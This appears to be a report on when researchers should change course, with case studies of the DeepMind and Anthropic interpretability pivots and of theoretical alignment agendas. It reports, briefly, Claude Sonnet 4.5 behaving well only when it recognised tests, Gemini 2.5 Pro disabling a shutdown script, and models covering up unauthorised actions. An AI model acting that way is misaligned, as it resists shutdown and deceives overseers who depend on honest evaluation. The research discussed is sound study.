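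The average pivot shrank slowly from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then grew to 0.242 in 2025. In 2025, 35.5 per cent of the scientists published in a field new to them, up from 30.4 per cent in 2022. Established scientists accounted for nearly all the growth in pivots, with their average rising from 0.223 to 0.256, while junior scientists' pivots hardly changed.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that established scientists have the networks, money and freedom to use new tools to change direction, while juniors need to build a recognisable specialism to get funding and jobs. That is reasonable, but their data only loosely link the change to the tools. They estimated language model use from the style of each paper, and by this measure younger scientists used the tools more, but their pivots did not grow. Scientists whose writing showed heavy use were also more adventurous than others before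 2023, and the gap then widened.

The rise may partly reflect other things that changed at about the same time, such as remote collaboration and funding priorities. It was largest among scientists in low- and middle-income countries where English is not the main language, from 0.270 to 0.315, and the researchers attribute that increase mostly to China.

Zheng and colleagues also do not report whether the larger pivots succeeded. Citations to papers from 2024 and 2025 are only beginning to accumulate, and Bao, Lu and Li needed several years of data before they could see the reward for moving. A founder can conclude from this study that large moves by established people are becoming more common, but not that the penalty for them has shrunk.

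Both this study and Hill and colleagues' count every paper that carries a scientist's name, including those that a student or collaborator led. Senior biomedical scientists often run laboratories and sign all their laboratories' papers. If a new student brings a new method, the head of the laboratory seems to have pivoted without learning anything. Some of the growth among established scientists may therefore be growth in what their teams attempt. This may be good enough for a funder, since the work gets done. But Ines does much of the mathematics of goal recovery herself, so the figures may make a change of direction look easier than it would be for her.

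## Worked case: two interpretability teams that changed course

Career records show that researchers changed course, but rarely why. Two teams in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal calculations, have published their reasons. Both set out to reverse-engineer networks completely. Google DeepMind's team gave up that aim in 2025, and Anthropic's team moved much of its effort elsewhere over the following year.

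Both teams relied heavily on the sparse autoencoder. A neural network turns an input, such as text, into long lists of numbers called activations, one from each neuron. Early studies found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads its concepts across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hoped each feature would stand for one concept.

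### Google DeepMind's work on autoencoders

In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed the activations and how few features it needed. These scores improved, but every autoencoder still left errors, and the team couldn't say how small the errors had to be before the method was useful.

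Suppose the team began with a 50 per cent estimate that autoencoders would one day give a clean breakdown of a model. Better scores were likely either way, say 90 per cent if the hope was sound and 80 per cent if it wasn't, so seeing them raises the estimate only to 53 per cent. A comparison with a simple rival method is far more informative. If a sound method wins 70 per cent of the time and an unsound one 20 per cent, a single loss lowers the estimate from 50 to 27 per cent, and a second, independent loss lowers it to 12. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how a team can improve its scores for months and learn almost nothing about whether to continue.

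Later the team compared two classifiers trained to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, testing them on kinds of prompt that the training had not covered. One used a few autoencoder features, and the other was a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The team had predicted that the autoencoder version would cope better with unfamiliar prompts because it was easier to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that it did worse, and said that the team was deprioritising fundamental research on autoencoders. The team also got poor results when it used autoencoders for unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model.

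Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods did about as well even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, added that newer autoencoders reconstructed activations better but did no better on tasks like these. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, belonged to the DeepMind team, so it is not a fully independent confirmation. It does show that members of the team were willing to publish results against the method they had spent a year on.

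Autoencoders still have one clear use, since their features can suggest what to look for when researchers don't know. For example, they helped reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. They also helped in another study, where researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues to find it. However, a simple semantic search of the training documents also worked well, so that success is less impressive than it first seemed.

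Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says that the team made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had measured its work against objective tasks. Nanda, the team's leader, said in a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. By his own estimate, then, the team lost about six months to the wrong measure, which is short compared with the three years of new data that barely changed the lunar scientists' views.

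### From dropping a method to dropping a goal

The March 2025 decision was about a tool, but in July Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his hopes had also changed. Wiblin's summary was that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead" and that Nanda had moved from a low chance of a huge success to a high chance of a medium one. This is almost exactly a move from a radical bet to a safer project.

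Whether changing course was a good move depends on the old agenda's chance of success. In the example from the start of this report, a long shot worth 100 units beat the safe project as long as its chance of success was above 6.4 per cent. "Probably dead" could describe a 3 per cent chance, which in that example would favour switching, or a 20 per cent chance, which would favour staying.

The December post turned the change of view into a policy. The team listed several obstacles to reverse engineering a whole network:

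- Superposition seemed to extend across a network's layers as well as within them.
- Autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away.
- Networks often compensate when a researcher disables a part, which muddies experiments.
- Models now work through long chains of reasoning and tool use, so there is much more to explain than one pass through the network.

The team also had a reason unrelated to failure, which was that models had started to do things worth investigating. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to zero, because the model recognised the tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic calculated the difference between the model's activations on one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. This technique, called steering, weakened the model's awareness of being tested,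 and the misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, although the DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would have expected them to make such a job easier.

The Sonnet result confirmed the team's decision to deprioritise autoencoders months after they had made it, though people often cite it as a reason for the pivot. The result also depends on the assumption that the subtracted quantity carried no misaligned content of its own. The DeepMind team notes that it might have, though they don't think it did.

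Google DeepMind now asks its researchers to choose a proxy task, an objective test that tracks progress towards the real goal, and to try the simplest methods on it first. In the team's study of shutdown, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to turn it off, even when users had asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems came first. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it complied every time, so they stopped there without needing specialised tools.

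A researcher attached to a method would have found a reason to use it anyway. Still, reading the model's reasoning happened to be enough for this problem, and a model that hid its motives would be a harder test of the policy.

### Anthropic's shift to nearer-term work

As late as March 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its approach as finding the features a model uses and then tracing the circuits through which they interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

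One of Lindsey's reasons is that people can learn less than before from what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes tools that inspect activations directly more important. Another reason is a series of incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted, and interpretability researchers are well placed to find out.

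Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations on its products, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Some of these reasons would hold even if the old programme had gone well, and others would not. Quick, practical tools would still have been needed because of the incidents and the decline in readable reasoning. The difficulty of a complete account, however, is a disappointment with the programme itself. DeepMind's post also gives both kinds of reason, but its strongest evidence is that the old method performed worse than simpler ones. Anthropic's stated case rests mostly on changed circumstances.

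The reasons teams give publicly for changing course need some discounting. People want to tell a flattering story about themselves, as Doody describes, so they find it more comfortable to say that the world has changed than that their plan was wrong. But the changed circumstances Lindsey cites aren't just an excuse, because anyone can check them against published incidents and measurements from two companies.

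A team that leaves a research programme because of circumstances has no reason to think the programme unsound, and can return to it. Anthropic never fully left. In June 2026 a contribution to its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described autoencoders as a valuable tool. In August Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, were still working towards reading a network like a computer program, but on a model with a single layer, which suggests how far off the full version was.

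### Whether neurons were a simpler option all along

The teams moved away from complete decomposition just as other researchers began to argue that it was easier than previously thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes that researchers can study individual neurons directly, without an autoencoder.

Nick Cammarata is an unusual critic of superposition because he helped establish it. In 2019 he and Chris Olah, later a leader of Anthropic's interpretability work, found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to read back. Cammarata now says that nothing reads it back, that this was the only such circuit he saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published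 a second. By his account, he and Olah misread a founding example of the theory, and he and the rest of the field built on it for about seven years.

Cammarata retrained the old image model, InceptionV1, with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and data the same. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after retraining. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7 per cent.

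Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the claim on a newer Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in its main computing layers, and the model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that triggered the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and the results are best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons mix unrelated things.

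Anthropic researchers published a related finding in November 2026, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment. Three months earlier, Turner and colleagues at the same company had started from the view that each neuron serves several features, depending on context. The emphasis had clearly changed, though both views can be true, since a neuron might serve several features but only one at a time.

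Three kinds of evidence would help to decide whether the field had missed a simpler method for years, as the chess players missed the shorter checkmate.

The most direct test would be to apply the tools of 2026 to the language models of 2023. If the old neurons turn out to be readable, the field overlooked them. If only recent models have readable neurons, the field was right to reject them at the time and the models changed. Cammarata's results give some support to both explanations. He found that even InceptionV1 with its original architecture wasn't hopelessly tangled, because its messiest neurons had spread into neighbouring concepts, not random ones. But he also credits newer architectures with making networks easier to read, and today's AI agents can examine far more neurons than any team could have by hand.

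Another test would be to try neurons on tasks where autoencoders failed, such as detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful prompts. Goodfire's researchers mainly measured how well people and models can describe neurons. But a method can produce accurate descriptions and still perform worse than a linear probe, as autoencoders did after a year of improving scores. Until someone runs this test, the neuron work is where autoencoders were in early 2024, with promising measures whose practical meaning is unclear.

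The third kind of evidence is whether anyone was studying neurons, and some people were. Tigges and colleagues list studies of neurons from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025, so the option was visible, but most of the field thought it a poor one. That is closer to what Dane calls entrenchment than to the Einstellung effect. One episode fits entrenchment particularly well. In 2022 Anthropic researchers found that a different activation function, the rule that sets a neuron's output, made some neurons easier to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition, whereas Cammarata would see it as a sign that architecture had been the problem all along. Their reading wasn't unreasonable, because the change also seemed to make some other features harder to find, as superposition would predict.

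*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous outside writer testingthewaters (2026), welcomes the new work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished architectures. It adds that interpretability was meant to explain and predict behaviour in unexpected situations, so the choice of texts on which researchers test neurons matters a great deal. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying Goodfire or working with it. Goodfire therefore has a financial interest in optimism about neurons, which is another reason to wait for the contest.

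If Cammarata is right, the first obstacle on the DeepMind team's list no longer applies. The others remain, because a network of readable neurons can still compensate for damage and run for thousands of steps. The autoencoder results of March 2025 were strong evidence against autoencoders but only indirect evidence against the goal of understanding networks completely. The team's later decision about that goal relied partly on superposition being real.

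### Whether anyone could have known earlier

One critic commented under the DeepMind post that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". The critic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety, blamed the approach's long dominance on a culture of genius worship.

A correct prediction of failure proves little by itself. If complete reverse engineering had a one-in-ten chance of success, anyone who forecast failure had a 90 per cent chance of being right without knowing anything about the method. A forecaster deserves more credit for saying in advance how the approach would fail.

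In July 2024, Bushnaq warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a language model usually cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq wrote that many people outside interpretability didn't realise this, perhaps partly because nearly all papers on autoencoders reported the loss on a scale that made it look small. Studying circuits would require inserting several autoencoders at once, which could lower performance further.

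Nanda replied that this seemed true. He added that the field didn't know how to judge an autoencoder's quality, and guessed that the method could be useful despite its errors. The warning came eight months before his team deprioritised the method.

This exchange shows that the DeepMind team's leader had heard the objection, understood it and agreed with much of it, so the alternative wasn't hidden from him as the three-move win was from the chess masters. He kept going because he guessed that a flawed tool could still be useful, which was sensible and turned out to be partly correct. But the team had no test of that guess that could settle whether to continue. Linear probes were well known and took little compute in July 2024, so the team could in principle have run its contest that month. The failure of autoencoders was foreseeable by mid-2024, but the evidence that anyone could have foreseen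 such a failure for interpretability as a whole in 2021 is much weaker.

The complaint about genius worship is harder to assess. It would fit the finding that a star scientist's presence can keep newcomers out of a field. But autoencoders also attracted people because they were new, clever and easy to improve on a numerical score, and researchers might have crowded into them even if the field had no famous names.

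### Whether the teams gave up on understanding

Other critics think that the teams were too quick to leave. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's practice of choosing work by its expected impact within about ten years. He expects this to steer people away from important science, because nobody can say in advance what a deep discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have named the uses of their theories before they had the theories. Ngo fears that the field is drifting away from science that might explain something basic about intelligence and towards engineering, which can reduce risk if things go well.

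Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disagreed. He thought that most progress in the world comes from engineering work, and that monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even without a theory of intelligence. During the exchange, Ngo accepted that "given up" was too strong, since he meant giving up on the most fundamental parts of the problem.

*the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related argument for research that takes a long time to show results. It argues that real understanding of neural networks may have benefits nobody can specify beforehand, and that judging the work by a chosen measure of safety will tend to miss them.

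DeepMind's team had answered part of this in advance. It acknowledged that it was giving up on complete reverse engineering, but called it one bet among several and said it did not want everyone to stop pursuing it. It also accepted that undirected science might produce the largest breakthroughs. Its claim was about what the next researcher to join should do, because interpretability already had plenty of people following their curiosity and too few checking their results against tasks.

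Ngo's examples are chosen with hindsight, as the deep-learning revolution was. Newton and Darwin are famous because their theories worked, and the people who pursued deep truths and found nothing have left no examples to cite. But the DeepMind team's argument also has a gap. If every team reasons the same way about where the next researcher should go, nobody will work on complete understanding, and two of the field's best-equipped teams made the same move within about a year. A funder looking at the whole field therefore has more reason to fund a few people to pursue complete understanding now than it did in 2024. The neuron results strengthen that case, since success is probably more likely now and fewer people are trying.

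### How hard it was for the leaders to leave

The two cases are evidence against any strong claim that senior researchers can't abandon their own agendas. Wiblin introduces Nanda as a founder of the field, and Lindsey had helped build Anthropic's circuit work. Both said publicly that the old aim had become less promising or less urgent, and redirected their teams.

Changing course was easier for these teams than it would be for Ines. DeepMind's team hadn't invented autoencoders. It adopted them after Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* and dropped them about a year and a half later. Both teams needed little retooling, because steering, probing and careful experiments on a model's internals are everyday interpretability work, and they now use these skills on different questions. DeepMind's researchers said they had a lot of autonomy, and nobody's salary depended on a grant for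 autoencoders.

Anthropic's larger team had an extra advantage because it could watch an alternative succeed within the company before changing course. Lindsey's group, which had only five people in late 2025, was already doing the newer kind of work and had produced the Sonnet result. A solitary founder has to compare an agenda they know well with one that exists only as a plan.

These two cases are also subject to selection bias. One commenter thanked Nanda because most people who pivot do so quietly, and people who stay put don't announce it. These two teams are known because they changed course, so their cases show that changing course is possible but not how common it is.

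The experience of Daniel Tan, an early-career researcher, is a rough comparison. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) describes becoming convinced that autoencoders would let researchers understand language models end to end, and committing fully. Tan built a visualisation tool at a hackathon, joined a training programme run by Nanda, worked on extending the method to more parts of a model, and looked, largely without success, for the circuits that make a small Google model refuse requests. After six months Tan left for more empirical work on how models behave.

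Tan had no reputation to protect and no theory of their own, yet was as committed as anyone on the DeepMind team, so total commitment doesn't require seniority. But Tan quit much more quickly, after six months and about three months before DeepMind's announcement. The wider mood was optimistic then, and Tan felt torn about leaving just as the field seemed about to get interesting.

Tan's reasons for leaving were mixed, so the case doesn't show that junior researchers see problems sooner. Tan cited disappointing experiments, a lack of mentors, mediocre research taste and, above all, little enthusiasm for the mathematics of the method. Someone with those reasons should probably leave whether or not the agenda is sound. A year later, in a comment on the DeepMind post, Tan wrote that the earlier essay had struggled to go beyond a general sense that the ambitious version wasn't working. The senior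 team took longer to decide, but had a test result that other researchers could check.

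## Judging founders who stay with a theoretical agenda

Google DeepMind's interpretability team could compare autoencoders with linear probes and see which did better, but a researcher trying to define an agent mathematically has no comparable test. A funder, or a student choosing a supervisor, still has to decide whether that researcher is patient or stuck. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge this from a research programme's record over time.

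### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos noticed that good scientists seldom drop a theory when an observation contradicts it. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members agree to keep, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. He judged programmes by these adjustments. In a progressive programme, they lead to predictions of new facts, some of which turn out to be true. In a degenerating programme, they only explain facts already known.

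The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice kept Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path the theory predicted, so he calculated where a planet would have to be to pull it off course. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. In 1859 he proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found it, and general relativity accounted for the oddity in 1915. Vulcan was a fair proposal at first, because astronomers could look for it, and became a bad one only as the searches kept failing.

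Lakatos set no time limit for a degenerating programme to recover, so Paul Feyerabend objected that the criterion could never establish that a scientist should stop. Lakatos conceded that a scientist may reasonably stay with such a programme, but only while publicly admitting its poor record. An outsider can therefore use the criterion to judge how an agenda is doing, but not to determine when its founder should quit.

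A mathematical agenda makes few predictions about observations, so "new facts" needs a wider reading. It can include a theorem that settles a problem somebody else posed, or a method that works on a real AI system. Theorems about the founder's own definitions count for less, because the founder can choose definitions that make the theorems come out. These questions apply the criterion to an agenda:

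1. **What did the founder forecast, and by when?** Without dates, nothing is ever late.
2. **What has the theory done that it wasn't built to do?**
3. **When something failed, did the repair create a new way to be wrong?** If Ines's software finds three goals in one model, she could say that the model switches between them. The repair is worth something only if she then predicts when it will switch.
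4. **Who outside the group has used the work or corrected it?**
5. **Does the founder describe the record as a fair critic would?**

### MIRI's private programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, was among the first organisations to work on alignment. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, described research that had begun the year before. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks through many small corrections. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped it would open a way to attack every basic alignment problem.

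MIRI also decided to keep its results private by default. Soares acknowledged that the signs of progress were mostly abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them. Outsiders could therefore judge the work only by how excited the researchers were about it.

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He couldn't tell whether the fault lay in their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. The slow pace was part of the reason for this judgement, because they believed that alignment researchers had a deadline.

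The founders did better at abandoning a bet than Mitroff's lunar theorists did. They stopped after about four years and said so plainly. But they kept their core beliefs. Soares wrote that the failure had not made MIRI any less pessimistic about other people's alignment proposals, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue the project. MIRI also continued its older work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason.

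The core beliefs then led MIRI to change its strategy. Malo Bourgon, by then its chief executive, announced the change in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction, so it turned to policy and public communication. A reader of the announcement welcomed this but pointed out that MIRI had recruited its staff for technical skill and optimism about solving alignment, which are not what policy work needs.

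MIRI linked its 2020 decision to a change of surroundings. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to shared houses in the countryside, where they found that they got feedback faster and ran more experiments on questions they disagreed about. They described dropping the 2017 directions as the biggest pivot to come out of this. This is one organisation's impression, but it fits Dane's idea that a changed environment makes an expert's thinking more flexible.

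In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee called a research push from 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. A long shot can be a good bet even if it fails, but when the results stay private, an outsider can't tell whether it was.

### Wentworth's yearly plans

John Wentworth's agenda is much easier to judge, because he publishes a plan most years and includes numbers in it. He studies natural abstractions, and hypothesizes that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts, such as "tree", because of how the world is structured. If so, people could find these concepts inside an AI system and direct the system towards the ones they mean.

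In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth explained why he expected to move faster than MIRI. MIRI had asked how to design an AI system with certain guarantees. Wentworth planned to study agents in general, including bacteria and markets, which would give him plenty of existing examples to check his theory against. He has since reported on his own forecasts.

| Forecast | What Wentworth reported later |
|---|---|
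| 2021: efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions by mid-2022 | 2022: this "basically didn't happen" |
| 2021: alignment researchers share a working paradigm in about five years | 2022: ahead of schedule. 2024: he had largely given up hope of it |
| 2021: better than even odds that the plan works in time | 2024: definitely below 50 per cent |
| His private estimate in 2021: three years for the core theory, five to make it practical | 2025: one rigorous result to build on, and the next not yet found |

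He missed most of these, but outsiders know that only because he wrote them down and revisited them. In *The Plan* (2022) he named the warning sign for his own agenda as theory running ahead of expectations while practice falls behind. He judged the gap too small to worry about yet.

His main theoretical result since then concerns natural latents. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* introduces them with two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a list of numbers. Alice thinks of the numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network. Alice wants to know which of her concepts must correspond to something in Bob's model. The die's bias must, because she could estimate it from any large batch of rolls and, once she knows it, one batch gives no further information about another. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell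 showed that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a concept corresponds to something in the other agent's model.

Part of this work answered criticism from Soares, who had hoped for a similar theory himself. He questioned Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours and still found the technical claims oversold. In 2023 he complained that one central theorem held only for infinitely many variables and so did not apply to the world's finitely many windows. *Natural Abstractions*, by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, gave formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results that year and criticised the agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. By the end of 2023, natural latents could handle approximation, which Wentworth agreed had been the biggest problem with his mathematics. In Lakatos's terms this was a good repair, because it made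 the theory apply to finite, messy systems where it could fail.

A later episode also reflects well on the group. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with at most nine times the error. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. In the 2026 post *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, Lorell announced a computer-checked proof, produced with the help of language models, in which the factor was 1,771 instead of nine. Readers soon reduced it to 96. If the original error is 0.01 bits, a factor of 1,771 guarantees only that the new error is below about 18 bits, which is nearly worthless, while a factor of 96 guarantees that it is below one bit. Numerical tests suggest the true factor is near 2. One reader who worked on the problem for fun doubted that it mattered much to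 the wider agenda.

The agenda has done worse when applied to real systems. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months building an image editor based on natural latents. It didn't work well, and they called the project a major mistake because they learned so little from it. They had expected a quick attempt to fail whether or not the theory was right, so they couldn't use its failure to judge the theory.

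The plan has become harder to refute. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth explained that he works on obstacles that many plans share. When he widened his choice of alignment targets in 2022, his daily research did not change. This may be good strategy, but an agenda that every plan supposedly needs can survive the failure of any one of them. The case for it would weaken if people made good progress without it, and there is some sign of that. Wentworth wrote in 2022 that translating a network's internals into ordinary language is close to useless without some accompanying mathematical structure. Anthropic's monitors now rely on such translations.

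In *The Plan* (2025) Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the plan had changed little and that the search for the next result was "wide open". They intended to stay with foundations until very late in the game. The 2021 version set a specific point for changing strategy, when advanced AI was 18 to 24 months away. A funder should ask which rule now applies. One reader commented that Wentworth and Lorell were attempting a general theory from too few examples and should first study particular concepts in detail.

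### Kosoy's and ARC's agendas

Vanessa Kosoy set out the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. She wants its theory of agents to be strong enough to prove that an AI system will do what its users want. Most guarantees in learning theory hold only if the true environment is among the possibilities the learner considers, and no real learner can consider anything as complicated as the whole world.

In 2020 Kosoy and Alex Appel addressed this problem with infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent uses a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 per cent. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 units in any weather, and leaving it is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. An agent that assumed a 45 per cent chance of rain would leave the umbrella, because the expected value of doing so is 5.5 units. An infra-Bayesian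 agent would take it, because leaving it would be worth only 4 if the chance of rain were 60 per cent.

This was a deep repair, since Kosoy changed how the theory represents uncertainty but kept the demand for provable guarantees. In 2020 MIRI described it as some of its most interesting public work and said it seemed to apply to other problems too, including decision theory and how an agent can reason about itself. Lakatos would hope to see this, as long as the later applications hold up. Kosoy has since proved results about simpler learning problems within the framework. But these theorems concern idealised agents, so the behaviour of a new language model can't contradict them. The work is therefore progressive as mathematics, but it hasn't been tested as a route to safe AI.

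Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof. Suppose a model causes harm only when two conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in 1,000. Someone with no reason to connect the conditions would estimate the chance of harm on a random input at one in a million. At that rate, testing 10,000 random inputs would probably reveal no harm. They would raise the estimate if they found that the same part of the network drives both conditions. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described what a general method for such estimates should do, and left finding one as an open problem.

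A critic wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that this amounted to solving alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs", even though nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment. ARC did later run experiments. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the chances of very rare outputs in small language models. Extrapolating from the models' activations, the approach closer to ARC's theory, beat random sampling but did worse than a sampling method that searches for inputs likely to produce the output. Christiano left that year for a government post. In late 2025 Neyman reported that ARC had reorganised its work around outperforming sampling.

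That goal requires beating a simple baseline, the kind of test DeepMind's team set up for autoencoders, so ARC's agenda is the easiest of the four to prove wrong from now on.

| Question | MIRI's 2017 directions | Natural abstractions | Learning-theoretic agenda | Heuristic arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts | None in public | Several, mostly missed | Broad aims | A clear contest since 2025, undated |
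| Unplanned successes | None in public | None on a real system | Possibly, within theory | None yet |
| Repairs that add risk | Dropped, not repaired | Yes, in the mathematics | Yes, in the mathematics | Yes, in the choice of goal |
| Outside checking | Impossible | Frequent, with errors found | Little | Some |
| Candid record | Yes, at the end | Yes, yearly | Occasional reports | Yes, including a loss |

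### Whether a good agenda should attract followers

Soares argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't "stack". Able and original newcomers start their own research directions. In his examples, Yudkowsky and Christiano don't speed each other up, and neither Wentworth nor Kosoy speeds up anyone else on the list. Assistants might double a founder's pace, but Soares had tried and failed to get several leaders to work in the same direction. If every founder's path takes 30 years, adding founders doesn't make the field finish any sooner. He thought this was a normal way for a field to start, but worrying when time is short.

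Hilton replied that interpretability and the study of how people can supervise stronger AI systems had both grown, with several groups sharing the work. He suggested that some founders who have worked on a direction for many years, and tried and failed to win anybody over, may be alone because the direction is not very productive. He did not apply this to anyone in particular, and he expected good directions to gain momentum, even if slowly.

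Hilton's point is sound, but it provides only moderate evidence. Suppose a promising agenda has a 60 per cent chance of attracting at least one able, independent researcher within seven years, and a poor one has a 30 per cent chance. If an agenda starts with a 10 per cent chance of being promising, failing to attract anyone lowers that chance to about 6 per cent. The pioneers of neural networks would have failed this test for long periods, and sparse autoencoders would have passed it easily.

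People's reasons for staying away from an agenda are more informative than how many stay away. A skilled person who spends months on an agenda and leaves with a specific objection, as Soares did with Wentworth's, provides much better evidence than a hundred people who never looked. Wentworth did win over Lorell, however, and he estimates that working with Lorell roughly tripled his own productivity, a larger gain than Soares's argument allows for.

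### Wentworth on the drift towards easy problems

If researchers choose problems because they are easy, a shortage of followers is weak evidence about an agenda's value. Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that they do, comparing them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his account, a newcomer who tries a hard problem sees after a few months that they are getting nowhere and leaves, while another who picks an easier problem produces something tangible and gets more funding. The field can fill up with easy work this way without anyone being dishonest. Wentworth adds that people also flinch from hard problems within seconds of seeing no way in, and justify it afterwards.

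*What just happened?*, a 2026 history by a former OpenAI researcher, describes a drift of this kind. Around 2018, Christiano and others proposed theoretical schemes for supervising AI systems more capable than people. The engineering that followed was mostly training models on human ratings, which helped produce ChatGPT but had little to do with the theory. The same researcher now supports agent foundations as a way to align ordinary neural networks instead of replacing them, a purpose that earlier theorists had overlooked.

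On this view, a person who won't leave a hard problem supplies something the field lacks. But Wentworth says that the newcomer who left was right about having made no headway. Instead of stubbornness, he recommends recruiting people with about as much technical knowledge as a physics postdoc, who can see a way into the problem, and giving them a community of their own. By his own argument, a founder has a good reason to persist only while making headway.

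One of his critics argued that most theorists must be wrong, since they disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, and guessed that persisting with unproductive agendas has done as much damage as the streetlight effect. Another recalled that many academics once dismissed larger language models as an unoriginal trick, although scaling them up turned out to work.

The drift argument is also very convenient for an isolated founder, who can always attribute a lack of colleagues to the difficulty of the problem. The founder can then answer Hilton's objection without putting the agenda to any new test.

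### When stubborn individuals help a field

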